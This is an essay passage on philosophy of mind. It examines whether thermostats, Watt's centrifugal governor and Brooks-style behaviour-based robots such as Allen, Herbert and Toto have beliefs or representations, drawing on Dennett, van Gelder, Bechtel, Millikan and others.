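Blindsight raises the same issue for perception. Damage to the visual cortex can blind people in part or all of their visual field. In a typical test, the experimenter sometimes presents a stimulus in the blind area and asks whether anything is there. The patients insist that they see nothing, and may protest that they can't answer. When pressed, they are often right, though not very reliably. Some information from the eye evidently reaches the processes that produce their answers, but without the awareness and confidence of normal sight. Steiner thinks that the contents in blindsight and implicit learning are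 probably explicitly represented in the brain, even though the person knows them only implicitly.

Dienes and Perner suggest how an explicit content might fail to be reportable. If an experimenter flashes the word "butter" too briefly for a participant to notice, the participant becomes more likely to say "butter" when asked to name milk products, but can't answer when asked which word has just appeared. On their account, the participant has a representation with the content "butter" but doesn't represent that a word was flashed. The participant does better when invited to guess, because they can then say whatever comes to mind. To know something explicitly in the fullest sense, a person must also represent that they know it.

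Kirsh's point about users also helps here, because one person contains many users. Dienes and Perner cite findings that people use unconscious visual information to touch an object, whereas pointing to it relies on conscious information that visual illusions can distort. Information about the object's location may therefore be easy to use for the process that guides the hand but inaccessible to the one that produces speech. When someone can't report a content, the process that produces speech has failed to access it, but another process in the same person may be reading a token of it without difficulty.

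## Thermostats and steam engine governors: does a part that tracks something represent it?

The process that guides a person's hand is a much simpler user than the person, and a thermostat contains an even simpler one. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other. When the strip bends far enough, it touches an electrical contact, which turns on the boiler. As the room warms, the strip straightens and breaks the circuit. Turning the dial moves the contact, which changes the temperature at which the strip touches it.

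The strip in a thermostat tracks the room's temperature, so the boiler usually turns on and off when it should. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) thought this was enough for simple beliefs. The philosopher John Searle once asked him which beliefs his thermostat had. According to Searle's account in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), McCarthy replied that it had three: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that it is just right. Searle called this his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of the computer.

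McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for devices whose workings we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for systems we only partly understand. Even someone who has the complete text of a program may be unable to observe its current state, and simulating the program and its surroundings could be a billion times too slow. A programmer can often find a fault by asking what false belief would explain the program's behaviour, then looking for the cause of that belief.

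Describing even a thermostat as having beliefs can make it easier to use. The instructions for one electric blanket warn that a control left on a cold window sill will "think" the entire room is cold and make the bed too hot. A reader can work out where to put the control without knowing anything about its circuit.

McCarthy doubted that anyone could write a general definition of when any machine, in any state, believes a given sentence. He suggested judging a whole scheme of beliefs at once. Let *B*(*s*, *p*) mean that, under scheme *B*, the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. The definition is then a condition β(*W*, *M*, *B*), which holds when *B* is a good scheme for the machine *M* in the world *W*. A good scheme assigns the beliefs we would expect the machine to have, including false ones. For a thermostat, it might assign "it's too cold" to every state with a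 closed circuit and "it's too hot" to every state with an open one. The switch has only these two positions, so the third belief, "it's just right", would have to correspond to something else, such as how far the strip has bent. This approach doesn't require a separate token for each belief.

Ascribing even one belief to a thermostat may fail McCarthy's own test of legitimacy, though. If Ben hears that Ana believes the room is too cold, he will expect her to put on a jumper, complain, or check whether someone has left a window open. If he hears the same about a thermostat, he learns very little beyond what its switch is doing.

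### Dennett's strategy for finding believers

Dennett built a general theory of belief on similar ideas. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one works out its behaviour from its make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent.

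To take the intentional stance toward a system, we assume that it is rational and ask what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. These beliefs are mostly the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. We then ask what it ought to want. For people, the basic desires include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Finally, we predict that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually relies on true ones. For example, Ben may falsely believe that there is no milk because he truly believes that Ana wrote a note saying so and that she is normally careful.

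According to Dennett, being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively. Such a system holds a particular belief if and only if the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief. He contrasts this with the view that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal condition that a sufficiently good examination could find. He still holds that whether a system has a belief is perfectly objective, unlike whether someone has style, which depends on who is asking. But we can detect beliefs only by adopting the intentional stance.

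Robert Nozick objected to this claim. Suppose Martians could predict everything we do by calculating the motions of our particles. We would be to them what thermostats are to engineers, so it seems that for them we would not be believers.

Dennett replies by imagining a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband tells her that he will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating many details, such as that the car will slow down at a crossroads five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's success without these calculations would look like magic to him. The Martian has missed a real pattern, because the bottle would still have arrived if the husband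 had taken a different route or moved slightly differently. Dennett concludes that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but its success in predicting behaviour is a matter of fact.

The pattern doesn't always determine what someone believes. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, the strategy may give no clear answer, and Dennett thinks there is then no fact about exactly what they believe. Two interpretations of someone could also be about equally good. A representationalist would expect the person's stored tokens to determine what they believe in at least some of these cases.

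### Why a richer thermostat has more definite beliefs

If belief requires only successful prediction, far too many things may count as believers. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in the room where he is speaking. Suppose it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because everyone already knew that it would do nothing, and he merely chose beliefs and desires to fit that.

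The thermostat is a slightly better candidate for belief, since someone who doesn't understand its mechanism can learn something by treating it as a believer. But it isn't clear what its beliefs are about. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and an engineer could connect the same mechanism to other equipment to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett therefore reduces its belief to something like "the *A* is too *F*", with a desire that leads it to do *K*. Nothing in the mechanism makes *A* a room rather than a tank, and we say that its belief concerns a particular boiler only because wires connect the thermostat to that boiler.

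Dennett then gives the device an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people, an ear to hear them say they are cold, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Its state for "the room is too cold" now has many possible causes and uses. The device would no longer work if an engineer connected it to a water tank, because it would still look for shivering people and order fuel. As the device gains more connections with the world, fewer interpretations make sense of all its states together.

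He credits McCarthy with a comparison to code-breaking. An intercepted message of just two letters, XQ, might mean "at", "no", "up" or many other words. With a hundred pages in the same cipher, a code-breaker is very unlikely to find two quite different readings that both make sense throughout. In this comparison, a thermostat is like the two-letter message and a human being is like an immense archive.

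Dennett holds that there is "no magic moment" between the simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world around it. A representationalist would look for representations in a system before attributing beliefs to it. Dennett thinks we first discover that the intentional strategy works on the system, and then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations. On his view, a state is a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour of such a system.

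Dennett still expects complex believers to have elaborate representations inside them. As a system becomes able to do more, its internal complexity tends to multiply, yet the brain remains compact and fast. It must use an economical method that it can extend almost without limit, and the only such method we know is a language. Dennett therefore thinks that some version of Fodor's language of thought, loosely interpreted, will probably turn out to be right. But he regards this as a hypothesis about how believers work, and its failure would not show that people lack beliefs.

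Searle could fairly answer that the simple thermostat still has beliefs, however meagre. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a way to exclude it. An animal looks for food in many different ways in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some unites behaviours that nothing else unites. Bennett's unity condition requires explanations in terms of beliefs and desires to do this. A thermostat seems to fail the condition, since the bending strip already explains every case in which the switch closes. Dennett's enriched version would probably pass, because it might buy fuel on one day and repair a draughty window on another. This is a better reason to deny the thermostat beliefs than the fact that engineers understand it, since they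 might one day understand us too.

### How the governor works

An interpretationist who accepts that the thermostat has beliefs should accept that James Watt's centrifugal governor has them too. The governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed, so one could say that it believes the engine is running too fast and wants to slow it down. Yet in 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed the governor as a model of how a mind might work without representations.

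A steam engine's speed tends to vary, for example when a factory connects or disconnects its looms. Watt's governor has a vertical spindle that turns with the engine's flywheel. Two hinged arms hang from it, each with a metal ball at the end. As the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and rise. The arms pull on a linkage that partly closes the steam valve, so the engine gets less steam and slows down. If the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

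Van Gelder gives this equation for the arms:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, and n is the gearing, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The length of the arms is l, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r is a constant for friction at the hinges. The left side is the rate at which the arms' angular speed is changing. The first term on the right is the effect of the rotation, which swings the arms outwards. The second is the effect of gravity, which pulls them back, and the third is friction, which stops them from swinging back and forth forever.

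When the arms settle at a steady angle, they have no angular speed or acceleration, so the left side and the friction term are both zero. The two remaining terms must then balance:

(nω)² cos θ sin θ = (g/l) sin θ

If the arms aren't hanging straight down, sin θ isn't zero and we can divide both sides by it:

cos θ = g / (l(nω)²)

Suppose the arms are 0.3 metres long and the spindle makes 60 turns a minute, which is 2π or about 6.28 radians a second. Then cos θ = 9.81 / (0.3 × 6.28²), or about 0.83, and the angle is about 34 degrees. At 75 turns a minute, cos θ is about 0.53 and the angle is about 58 degrees. The same calculation gives the other values here:

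| Turns a minute | Steady angle |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0° |
| 60 | 34° |
| 75 | 58° |
| 90 | 68° |
| 105 | 74° |

Below about 55 turns a minute, the formula would require a cosine greater than 1, so the arms hang down whatever the speed. At high speeds, further increases raise them very little. An extra 15 turns a minute lifts them by 24 degrees when the spindle starts at 60, but by only about 6 degrees when it starts at 90. The angle is therefore a good guide to the speed only within a limited range.

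The equation treats the engine's speed as fixed, as if someone had disconnected the arms from the valve. In a working engine, the angle of the arms affects the valve opening, which affects the speed. A second equation therefore gives the speed's rate of change, which depends partly on the angle.

### Van Gelder's case against representation

Van Gelder contrasts Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one, which measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change, calculates how far to move the valve, and moves it. It then repeats the process. Such a machine would need tokens for the measured speed, the desired speed and the pressure.

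Watt's governor doesn't go through such steps. It has no token for the desired speed, which depends on the length of the arms and how the linkage connects them to the valve. In Dennett's terms, the target is at most tacit. Only the angle of the arms could plausibly be an explicit representation, and van Gelder admits it is tempting to say that this angle represents the engine's speed.

He gives several reasons for not saying that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. Bechtel (1998) sets them out in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. Ordinary explanations of the governor never mention representations, so the notion doesn't appear to explain anything. A correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make the angle represent the speed. Strictly speaking, the two don't even correlate except when the engine is running steadily. Suppose a factory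 disconnects some looms and the spindle speeds up from 60 to 75 turns a minute. The arms take time to rise, so for a moment they are still near 34 degrees, and the valve is still open by the amount that suited the old speed.

Van Gelder's main reason is that the angle and the speed determine each other all the time. He understands representation as one thing standing in for another. He thinks this relation is too simple to describe two quantities that change together continuously, and that only the mathematics of dynamical systems, with equations like those above, can describe them.

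### Bechtel's reply

Bechtel answers that van Gelder, in explaining the governor, describes the angle of its arms as standing in for the speed, even though he doesn't use the word "represents". The governor combines three parts that work on different principles. Steam pressure and the engine's load determine the speed of the flywheel, the rotation of the spindle determines the angle of the arms, and a mechanical linkage turns that angle into a valve opening. Because the flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, Watt added the arms to put information about the speed into a form the valve could use. Bechtel suspects that nobody mentions this because it is so obvious. If someone didn't understand the governor, the first thing to point out would be that the arms register the speed.

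He also quotes a definition by the AI pioneer Allen Newell: *X* designates *Y* relative to a process *P* if, when *P* takes *X* as input, what *P* does depends on *Y*. The governor easily fits this definition if *X* is the angle, *Y* is the engine's speed and *P* is the valve's operation.

Bechtel agrees that correlation isn't enough, but says that the angle represents the speed because the valve uses it. He also accepts the delay, because several steps may come between a cause and the effect that represents it, so the representation may be somewhat out of date. In the example with the looms, he could say that the angle briefly misrepresents the spindle as turning at 60. The angle and the speed continuously influence each other, but he sees no reason why a thing can't stand in for something that it also helps to change.

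He seems to be right on this last point. A shopkeeper's stock list records how many cartons of milk are in the shop, and the shopkeeper orders more when the number is low. The list and the stock affect each other, but the list still represents the stock. These changes come in separate steps, unlike the governor's, but Isaac's *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation* discusses a machine that works continuously, the MONIAC, which uses flowing water to model an economy. The level in one tank can affect the flow into another at every moment, and each level still stands for an amount of money. The water doesn't affect the economy it models. But if neither continuous change nor mutual influence rules out representation by itself, it is hard to see why the two together should.

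Isaac thinks that critics of representation have relied too much on intuitions about simple devices like the governor, and the same could be said of its defenders. Even if the angle of the arms could be a representation, we may gain nothing by calling it one. Anthony Chemero, who is sympathetic to van Gelder, has challenged defenders to explain what the notion of representation adds to the equations. Bechtel can reply that the equations don't explain why Watt put the arms there or show that an electronic speed sensor could replace them, but we can make both points in terms of function. The arms are there to close the valve when the engine runs too fast, and anything else that did this could replace them. To defend a stronger claim, Bechtel needs to explain what makes the valve a user of a representation rather than just the next part that moves.

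### Producers and consumers

The philosopher Ruth Millikan gave the best-known account of this kind. In her theory, a representation has a producer and a consumer. The producer's function is to make the representation under certain conditions, and the consumer's function is to respond in ways that succeed when those conditions hold. A thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. Bechtel allows for social as well as biological selection, which lets him apply the idea to machines that people design and keep in use.

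What a representation is about depends partly on its consumer, the system that uses it. Certain cells in a frog's retina fire when a small, blob-like shape moves across its view, and the frog responds in a way suited to catching bugs. That is why biologists call the cells bug detectors and not detectors of small moving blobs. If someone flicks a pellet past the frog and the frog shoots out its tongue, the cells have misrepresented the pellet as a bug.

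On Millikan's theory, a representation doesn't have to track anything reliably. Bechtel's example is a radiation leak detector that has produced only false alarms, because there has never been a leak. Its alarms still mean that there is a leak, because their purpose is to signal one and people respond to them that way. This would be hard to explain by correlation alone.

The governor also seems to pass Millikan's test. The spindle and arms are the producer, and their function is to set the angle according to the speed. The linkage and valve are the consumer. At each angle, they let through an amount of steam that is right only if the engine is running at the corresponding speed. If rust jams the arms at 34 degrees, the correct angle for a speed of 60, while the spindle is turning at 75, the valve stays too far open and the engine keeps running too fast. On Millikan's theory, the jammed angle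 has false content and still controls the valve. The puddle under Ana and Ben's fridge could not have false content, because it had no function and nothing used it.

Critics object that far too many things have producers and consumers. When someone pulls the trigger of a flintlock pistol, a flint strikes steel and makes a spark, which sets off the powder. The mechanism's function is to make a spark when someone pulls the trigger, and the powder's function is to explode when the spark reaches it. But it would be very odd to say that the spark represents the trigger as pulled, or informs the powder of this.

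The human body has similar mechanisms. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the brain triggers the release of vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. We can explain this by saying that a high concentration causes the hormone's release and that the hormone's function is to make the kidneys save water. Calling the hormone a representation of the blood's concentration would add nothing to this explanation.

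Bechtel's criteria face the same complaint. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blog post by a long-standing admirer of van Gelder's argument, allows that Bechtel may have a point, but notes that his criteria also cover ecological information, which is the structure in light or sound that an animal can use to learn about its surroundings. For instance, as a ball approaches a fielder, its image expands at a rate that depends on how soon it will arrive, and the fielder uses this to time the catch. If being informative and having a user are enough, the pattern of light might count as a representation, which few people on either side would accept.

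The governor is uncomfortably similar to the pistol. Its arms can take many positions, while the spark is either there or not, but this difference does little to show that the arms represent anything, because the amount of vasopressin in the blood can vary gradually too.

### Active consumers

The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks these examples lack an active consumer. Powder and kidneys are passive, in that the spark and the hormone simply make them do things. He contrasts them with ants, which rush towards the source of a chemical alarm signal. An ant can also turn and run for many other reasons, so explaining how it runs doesn't explain how it comes to run when there is an alarm. Representations are especially good at explaining the latter, because they coordinate behaviour with the conditions that make it appropriate.

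Butlin shows that we can't express this just by requiring that the consumer can do the same thing in response to something else. If a second organ released another hormone with the same effect on the kidneys, the kidneys would be just as passive as before.

He proposes instead that we look for two mechanisms: the narrowest one that has the function of behaving differently when the supposed representation is present, and the narrowest one that has the function of producing the resulting behaviour. If neither is part of the other, the consumer is active. In the ant, a mechanism that detects the chemical sets off a separate one that moves the legs. In the kidney, by contrast, the parts that respond to vasopressin belong to the machinery that takes up the water.

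On the most natural reading, the governor has no active consumer, because the linkage that responds to the angle of the arms is also part of the mechanism that reduces the flow of steam. But someone could count the linkage and the valve as two mechanisms, particularly if the engine driver can also close the valve with a hand lever. The governor might then pass the test, although adding a lever hardly seems enough to turn the angle into a representation. The test's result depends too much on where we draw the boundaries between mechanisms.

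Butlin offers his test as a sufficient condition, so the angle could fail it and still be a representation. He allows that some states may qualify because of how a system produces them. A bird can recognise a predator from many different patterns of light, so its state corresponds more closely to the predator than to any one pattern. The governor registers speed only through the rotation of the spindle. Dennett's enriched thermostat does much better on both counts. It can find out that the room is cold by looking, listening or reasoning, and the mechanism it uses to order fuel could be separate from the ones that detect the cold.

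### What job does the angle do?

Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, compares inner representations to the solid spheres of ancient astronomy. When people believed that the stars circled the Earth every day, the spheres explained how the stars kept their places relative to one another. Copernicus proposed that the Earth turned instead, so the stars could stand still and the spheres were no longer needed to explain anything, but he kept them anyway. Ramsey argues that cognitive scientists have similarly kept the notion of representation in newer theories of the mind, including many based on neural networks, where for the most part it no longer helps explain how the mind works.

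Ramsey asks readers to imagine an explanation of some mental ability that makes no use of representations. It would presumably describe inner states that respond to particular inputs and help cause particular outputs. But by a popular standard, those states would count as representing the inputs. That standard would make a theory of the mind without representations almost inconceivable, and Ramsey takes this as a sign that something has gone badly wrong. The word "representation" has often come to mean little more than "inner" or "causally relevant".

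He accepts that representations have an explanatory role in classical theories, which treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols. For example, someone could describe every voltage in a pocket calculator's adder without mentioning numbers, but to explain why the calculator gives correct sums, they would have to treat the voltage patterns as standing for numbers.

The governor doesn't seem to need an explanation in terms of representation. When the spindle speeds up, the balls rise, the arms pull the linkage, and the valve closes. This explains why the engine keeps a steady speed, and saying that the angle of the arms represents the speed adds almost nothing. That would change if the governor kept a record of when the factory started its looms each morning and opened the valve a minute beforehand. The load from the looms couldn't move the valve because it wouldn't be there yet, so the record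 would stand in for it. Bechtel calls the angle a very low-level representation and says long-range planning may need more sophisticated ones because it concerns things that aren't present.

Some critics think the problem is the idea of a user. Inman Harvey, who has used artificial evolution to design controllers for robots, says that people who talk about representations should specify who uses them and to whom they represent something. This is easy with the note on the fridge, which Ana wrote and Ben read. It is much harder with a brain state, and Harvey suspects that people who talk of inner representations are tacitly relying on a homunculus, a little man in the head who looks at them. The philosopher Peter Slezak has a related worry, that theorists supply the understanding themselves. An engineer looking at a diagram of the governor can see both the angle and the speed and knows how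 they correspond, so it is easy to forget that the valve has no such knowledge.

Dennett's answer to the problem of the homunculus is to replace the little man with a team of stupider ones, and each of those with a team of still stupider ones, until their jobs are so simple that a machine can do them. Van Gelder's imaginary computational governor has such a team, with one part to measure, another to compare and another to calculate. The valve in Watt's governor is about as simple as a user could be, so it contains no homunculus. But it does so little with the angle that we would have nearly as much reason to call the gunpowder in the pistol a user.

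A chess program's search routine falls somewhere between the valve and the little man. It combines a token for one position with the rules and with tokens for other positions, and it may choose quite different moves depending on the result. It understands nothing in Ben's sense, but what it does with one token depends on many others. The angle of the governor's arms has no other tokens to combine with and can only move the valve. If the angle represents the engine's speed, it does so in a sense too weak to support the claim that the governor believes anything.

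## Robots that avoid, explore and tidy up

An engine governor regulates one quantity, but a mobile robot in an office has to deal with walls, furniture and people. Until the mid-1980s, most roboticists assumed that it would need an inner model of them. The best-known robot with such a model was Shakey, which dates from 1969 to 1972. Brooks's *New Approaches to Robotics* describes how a separate computer analysed the pictures from Shakey's camera and recorded what they showed in a store of sentences in formal logic. When someone typed in a goal, a planning program used those sentences to work out a series of actions, such as going to another room and pushing a block out of the way.

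Shakey had many tokens, and they could be false. In some experiments, a person secretly moved a block while the robot was busy. Shakey's model still had the block in its old place, and the robot might register the change only later, if the block mattered to its current task. Shakey also needed bare, evenly lit rooms with dark skirting boards and specially painted blocks. Robots that used the same cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting often took one to five minutes to complete it, which is too slow for a room with people walking about.

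Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought the central model was the mistake, and in late 1984 he began building robots without one.

### Three layers

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) describes these robots as collections of parallel activities, each with its own connection to the world. The first, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonars, which measure distance by timing the echo of a sound pulse. It took a reading from each sonar every second.

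Allen's control system was a network of finite state machines, devices that are always in one of a limited number of states and change state according to their inputs. Brooks added timers and a few registers for holding numbers. The machines sent each other numbers along fixed wires. These numbers were typically eight bits long, which allowed only 256 possible values. A new number on a wire replaced the previous one even if the receiving machine had not used it, and in Brooks's robots a sender might easily produce ten messages for every one that the receiver examined.

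Brooks added the machines in three layers and tested the robot after each addition. The avoid layer keeps the robot from hitting things. One of its machines checks whether anything is straight ahead and, if so, sends a message that stops the wheels. Another treats each sonar reading as a push away from whatever returned the echo, with a strength proportional to 1/*d*², where *d* is the distance to the object. It adds the twelve pushes as vectors, and if the total is above a threshold, the robot turns to face the direction of the total push and drives that way.

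The wander layer picks a random heading about every ten seconds. It treats this heading as a pull, adds it to the pushes from the sonars, and sends the result to the wheels in place of the avoid layer's instruction. The explore layer looks for distant open space, blocks the wandering, and supplies a heading towards that space instead. It also tracks how far the avoid layer has diverted the robot and corrects for it.

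Suppose only the avoid layer is running and the robot is in an empty room, with every sonar reading 4 metres. The pushes cancel out, so it stays where it is. Then a woman approaches from the front. When she is 2 metres away, the push from her direction is 1/2², or 0.25, and the push from the wall behind the robot is 1/4², or about 0.06. The net push is 0.19, so if the threshold is 0.5, the robot doesn't move. At 1 metre, the push from her direction is 1 and the net push is about 0.94, so the robot turns around and drives away from her. If a chair is in its way, the machine that checks straight ahead stops it.

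With all three layers running, the robot might be heading for the far end of a corridor when a woman steps in front of it. It swerves around her, and then the explore layer turns it back towards the far end. She would naturally say that it saw her, got out of her way and remembered where it was going.

### Who has the representations?

Brooks used this question as a heading in his paper, and he answered that people like the woman in the corridor have the representations. He called such robots Creatures, and wrote that "it is only the observer of the Creature who imputes a central representation". Each layer connects the sensors to the wheels by its own route. An engineer who opened up the robot would find no place where the results of perception come together, and no part that decides what the whole robot will do. Layers competing for control of the wheels produce behaviour that looks coherent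 to someone watching.

He also denied that the robot had representations on a smaller scale. When one machine passes a number to another, he said, we can interpret the number only by looking at the state of both machines. The number 94 might be the strength of a push on one wire and a compass heading on another.

Brooks is right that the numbers mean nothing apart from the circuits that produce and use them, but this doesn't show that they represent nothing. The voltages in a calculator also depend on its circuits for their meaning, and Ana's note about the milk would mean nothing if nobody wrote or read English. Millikan's theory predicts this dependence, because it holds that what a token means depends on both its producer and its consumer. One machine in Allen produces a total push from the sonar echoes, and others use it to steer away from obstacles. The push seems to mean something like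 "there is something close on that side". It can be wrong, because a sound pulse may glance off a smooth wall and never return, so that the robot registers open space.

Brooks made a better argument when he considered the reply that his robots had implicit representations, since a suitable mapping could assign contents to all their numbers and connections. He wasn't happy to call these representations because they worked so differently from the usual kind. His robots had no variables to fill in and no rules to select by matching patterns, as a traditional program does. They also made no choices, because the state of the world largely determined what they did. This seems true of the avoid layer, which is much like the governor. The total push can only turn the robot or have no effect, and the layer handles a woman and a filing cabinet in the same way. The remark "it saw her" is therefore false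 if it implies a token about a person.

The remark that the robot remembered where it was going is harder to dismiss. While the robot is swerving, it faces another way, and its sonars may not detect the open space at the end of the corridor. The explore layer therefore has to store the heading and compare it with an estimate of how the robot has actually moved. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, a second paper from 1991, Brooks agrees that this layer selects a goal and does more than react, but he says it needs no explicit representations because it uses the same sort of machinery as the avoid layer. But a calculator also uses the same sort of transistors to store numbers as to add them, and a stored number is still a token. The stored heading has a good claim to be explicit in Dennett's sense, since it is in the right place, we can interpret it as a direction, and another machine reads it.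 If the wheels slip on a wet floor, the robot's estimate of its own movement will be false and it will set off the wrong way.

### Collecting cans

Herbert, which Jonathan Connell programmed in Brooks's laboratory, came closer to having no representations. Its task was to wander around looking for soda cans, pick one up and take it back to where the robot had started. Connell decided that no internal state should last longer than three seconds and that the modules should send each other no messages. Each module had its own sensors, and a fixed order of priority determined which one controlled the motors.

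The modules instead coordinated through physical changes they could sense. When a laser scanner found something shaped like a can, the module connected to it drove the robot until the arm was in front of the object. The arm received no message that a can was there, but its modules monitored the wheels and began to reach when the wheels stopped turning. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the arm would pull back just as if it had found the can itself.

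To get home, Herbert followed rules such as turning left after going south through a door. It had one set of rules for when its fingers were open and another for when they were around a can. Herbert picked up cans more than a hundred times and navigated for many hours. In one final demonstration it did the whole task, although its chips tended to shake loose within 15 minutes. Brooks says Herbert appeared to build maps and plan paths but did neither. In Cummins's terms, the way home was domain-implicit in Herbert's rules, because they led back to the starting point only in that particular building.

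The gap between Herbert's fingers worked as a kind of memory. It could last much longer than three seconds, and it determined which way Herbert turned at a door. If someone had replaced the can with a cardboard tube of the same width, Herbert would have carried the tube home. We could say that the gap falsely represented Herbert as holding a can, or that it correctly represented Herbert as holding something of that width. Nothing else in Herbert favours one reading over the other, because Herbert used the gap for so little. Dennett had the same difficulty in saying what a simple thermostat's belief was about.

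Many critics took Brooks to be saying that robots need no representations at all. He replied in *Intelligence Without Reason* that this criticism was invalid. He had rejected traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit representations of goals inside the machine, but he allowed partial models, in which a layer picks out only the aspects of the world that matter to its task. He summed up his earlier paper as showing that intelligent behaviour doesn't require "explicit manipulable internal representations". This thesis is more plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with his statement in the earlier paper that his robots never used tokens with any meaning.

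### Did Brooks remove the representations or the centre?

In *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, Müller (2007) argues that Brooks's real innovation was to get rid of central control, and that Brooks's robots have as much or as little representation as traditional AI systems.

Müller distinguishes between representing something for a person and having the function of representing it within a larger system. He borrows the example of a rock hanging from a tree in the garden of an Australian club, beside a sign explaining that it is raining if the rock is wet and windy if the rock is swinging. Visitors can learn about the weather from the rock, but nobody would say that it means anything to the rock. Müller thinks the same is true of traditional AI. The number 20 in a computer's memory looks like a representation because people can read numerals, whereas a setting of Allen's logic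 gates doesn't look like anything in particular. That is a difference in how easily we can read the two machines, and neither state means anything to the machine itself. The remaining difference is in their architecture. Shakey had a planner that used a single model of the world, and Allen had no such planner or model.

Müller is right that it doesn't matter whether an inner state looks like a symbol to us. Allen's stored heading supports him, since it shows that a robot without a centre can have tokens. But it doesn't follow that the two kinds of machine have the same amount of representation. Shakey's planner could combine a sentence about a block with sentences about rooms, and use the same sentences for different goals. Allen could use the total push only to steer. The machines use their inner states differently, and would do so even if nobody could read those states. Müller would answer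 that the planner doesn't understand its sentences. But a user that had to understand its tokens would already need beliefs, so representation can't require understanding.

The difference also has practical effects. Müller cites a standard textbook's complaints that Brooks's design fails when a robot has to combine sensor data over time in complicated ways, that the finished networks are hard to understand, and that the robot's task is difficult to change. Someone could give Shakey a new task by typing in a new goal, but an engineer would have had to change Allen's network to make it follow people instead of avoiding them. We would expect this if Shakey had a token for its goal while Allen's tendency to avoid things was an executed rule.

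### Are the robots' skills tacit representations?

Spitzer offers a different account, in which the layers of Brooks's robots tacitly represent how to get around a room, just as a calculator's circuitry tacitly represents how to add. On this view, Brooks's objections apply only to explicit representations. Spitzer also thinks it would be incoherent to advise engineers to give up representation altogether, because an intelligent system has to obtain and use information about its environment, and whatever conveys that information is a representation of some sort.

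This argument doesn't support the conclusion about tacit representation. Spitzer calls the wiring a tacit representation, but the wiring conveys no information about the room, since it is the same whether the room is empty or full of people. The sonar readings and the numbers on the wires do convey such information, so if the argument works, it shows that the numbers are representations. They would have to be explicit ones, since the robot uses them.

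Spitzer can still say that the wiring contains information about how to avoid obstacles, but Brooks could accept all the facts behind this description. He agrees that the robots are skilful and that their architecture is largely responsible. Calling the architecture a tacit representation doesn't change what we expect the robot to do, and it doesn't pick out anything in the robot that could be false. If an engineer set the threshold for the total push too high, Allen would bump into people because it was badly designed, without any part of it representing the room falsely.

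As an answer to what a robot believes, then, Spitzer's proposal is mostly a change of label, but it may be more useful as advice to researchers. Spitzer recommends studying which skills to build into an architecture, in what order to add them, and how a system could usefully change its own architecture. An engineer could follow all of this advice and still call the results skills.

### A map made of active parts

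Maja Mataric, also at MIT, built a robot called Toto that had no central model but did have a map. Her paper *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* describes three layers. The lowest is a set of reflex-like rules that make Toto follow the edges of walls and furniture. The middle layer detects landmarks, such as a long straight wall or a corridor, from sonar readings and the robot's motion. The top layer builds the map.

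Toto starts with a supply of identical, unused small networks of finite state machines. When it detects a new landmark, one of these networks comes to represent it and forms links to the networks for neighbouring landmarks. Each network, or node, then continually compares the landmark detector's latest output with a prediction based on its neighbours' messages, and also uses a rough position estimate from the compass. If these match well enough, the node becomes active, which means Toto is at that landmark.

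To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer excites the node for the destination. The excitation spreads from node to node, adding up distances as it goes. Suppose Toto is at the west wall and has to reach the north wall. One route goes along a corridor 3 feet from the west wall and 10 feet from the north wall. The other goes past some bookshelves 6 feet from the west wall and 4 feet from the north wall. The west wall's node receives a total of 13 feet by way of the corridor and 10 feet by way of the bookshelves, so Toto sets off for the bookshelves. Each node supplies only the direction to take from its own landmark, and no part of the robot ever has the whole route. If boxes block the way, Toto detects the failure, updates the map and takes the corridor.

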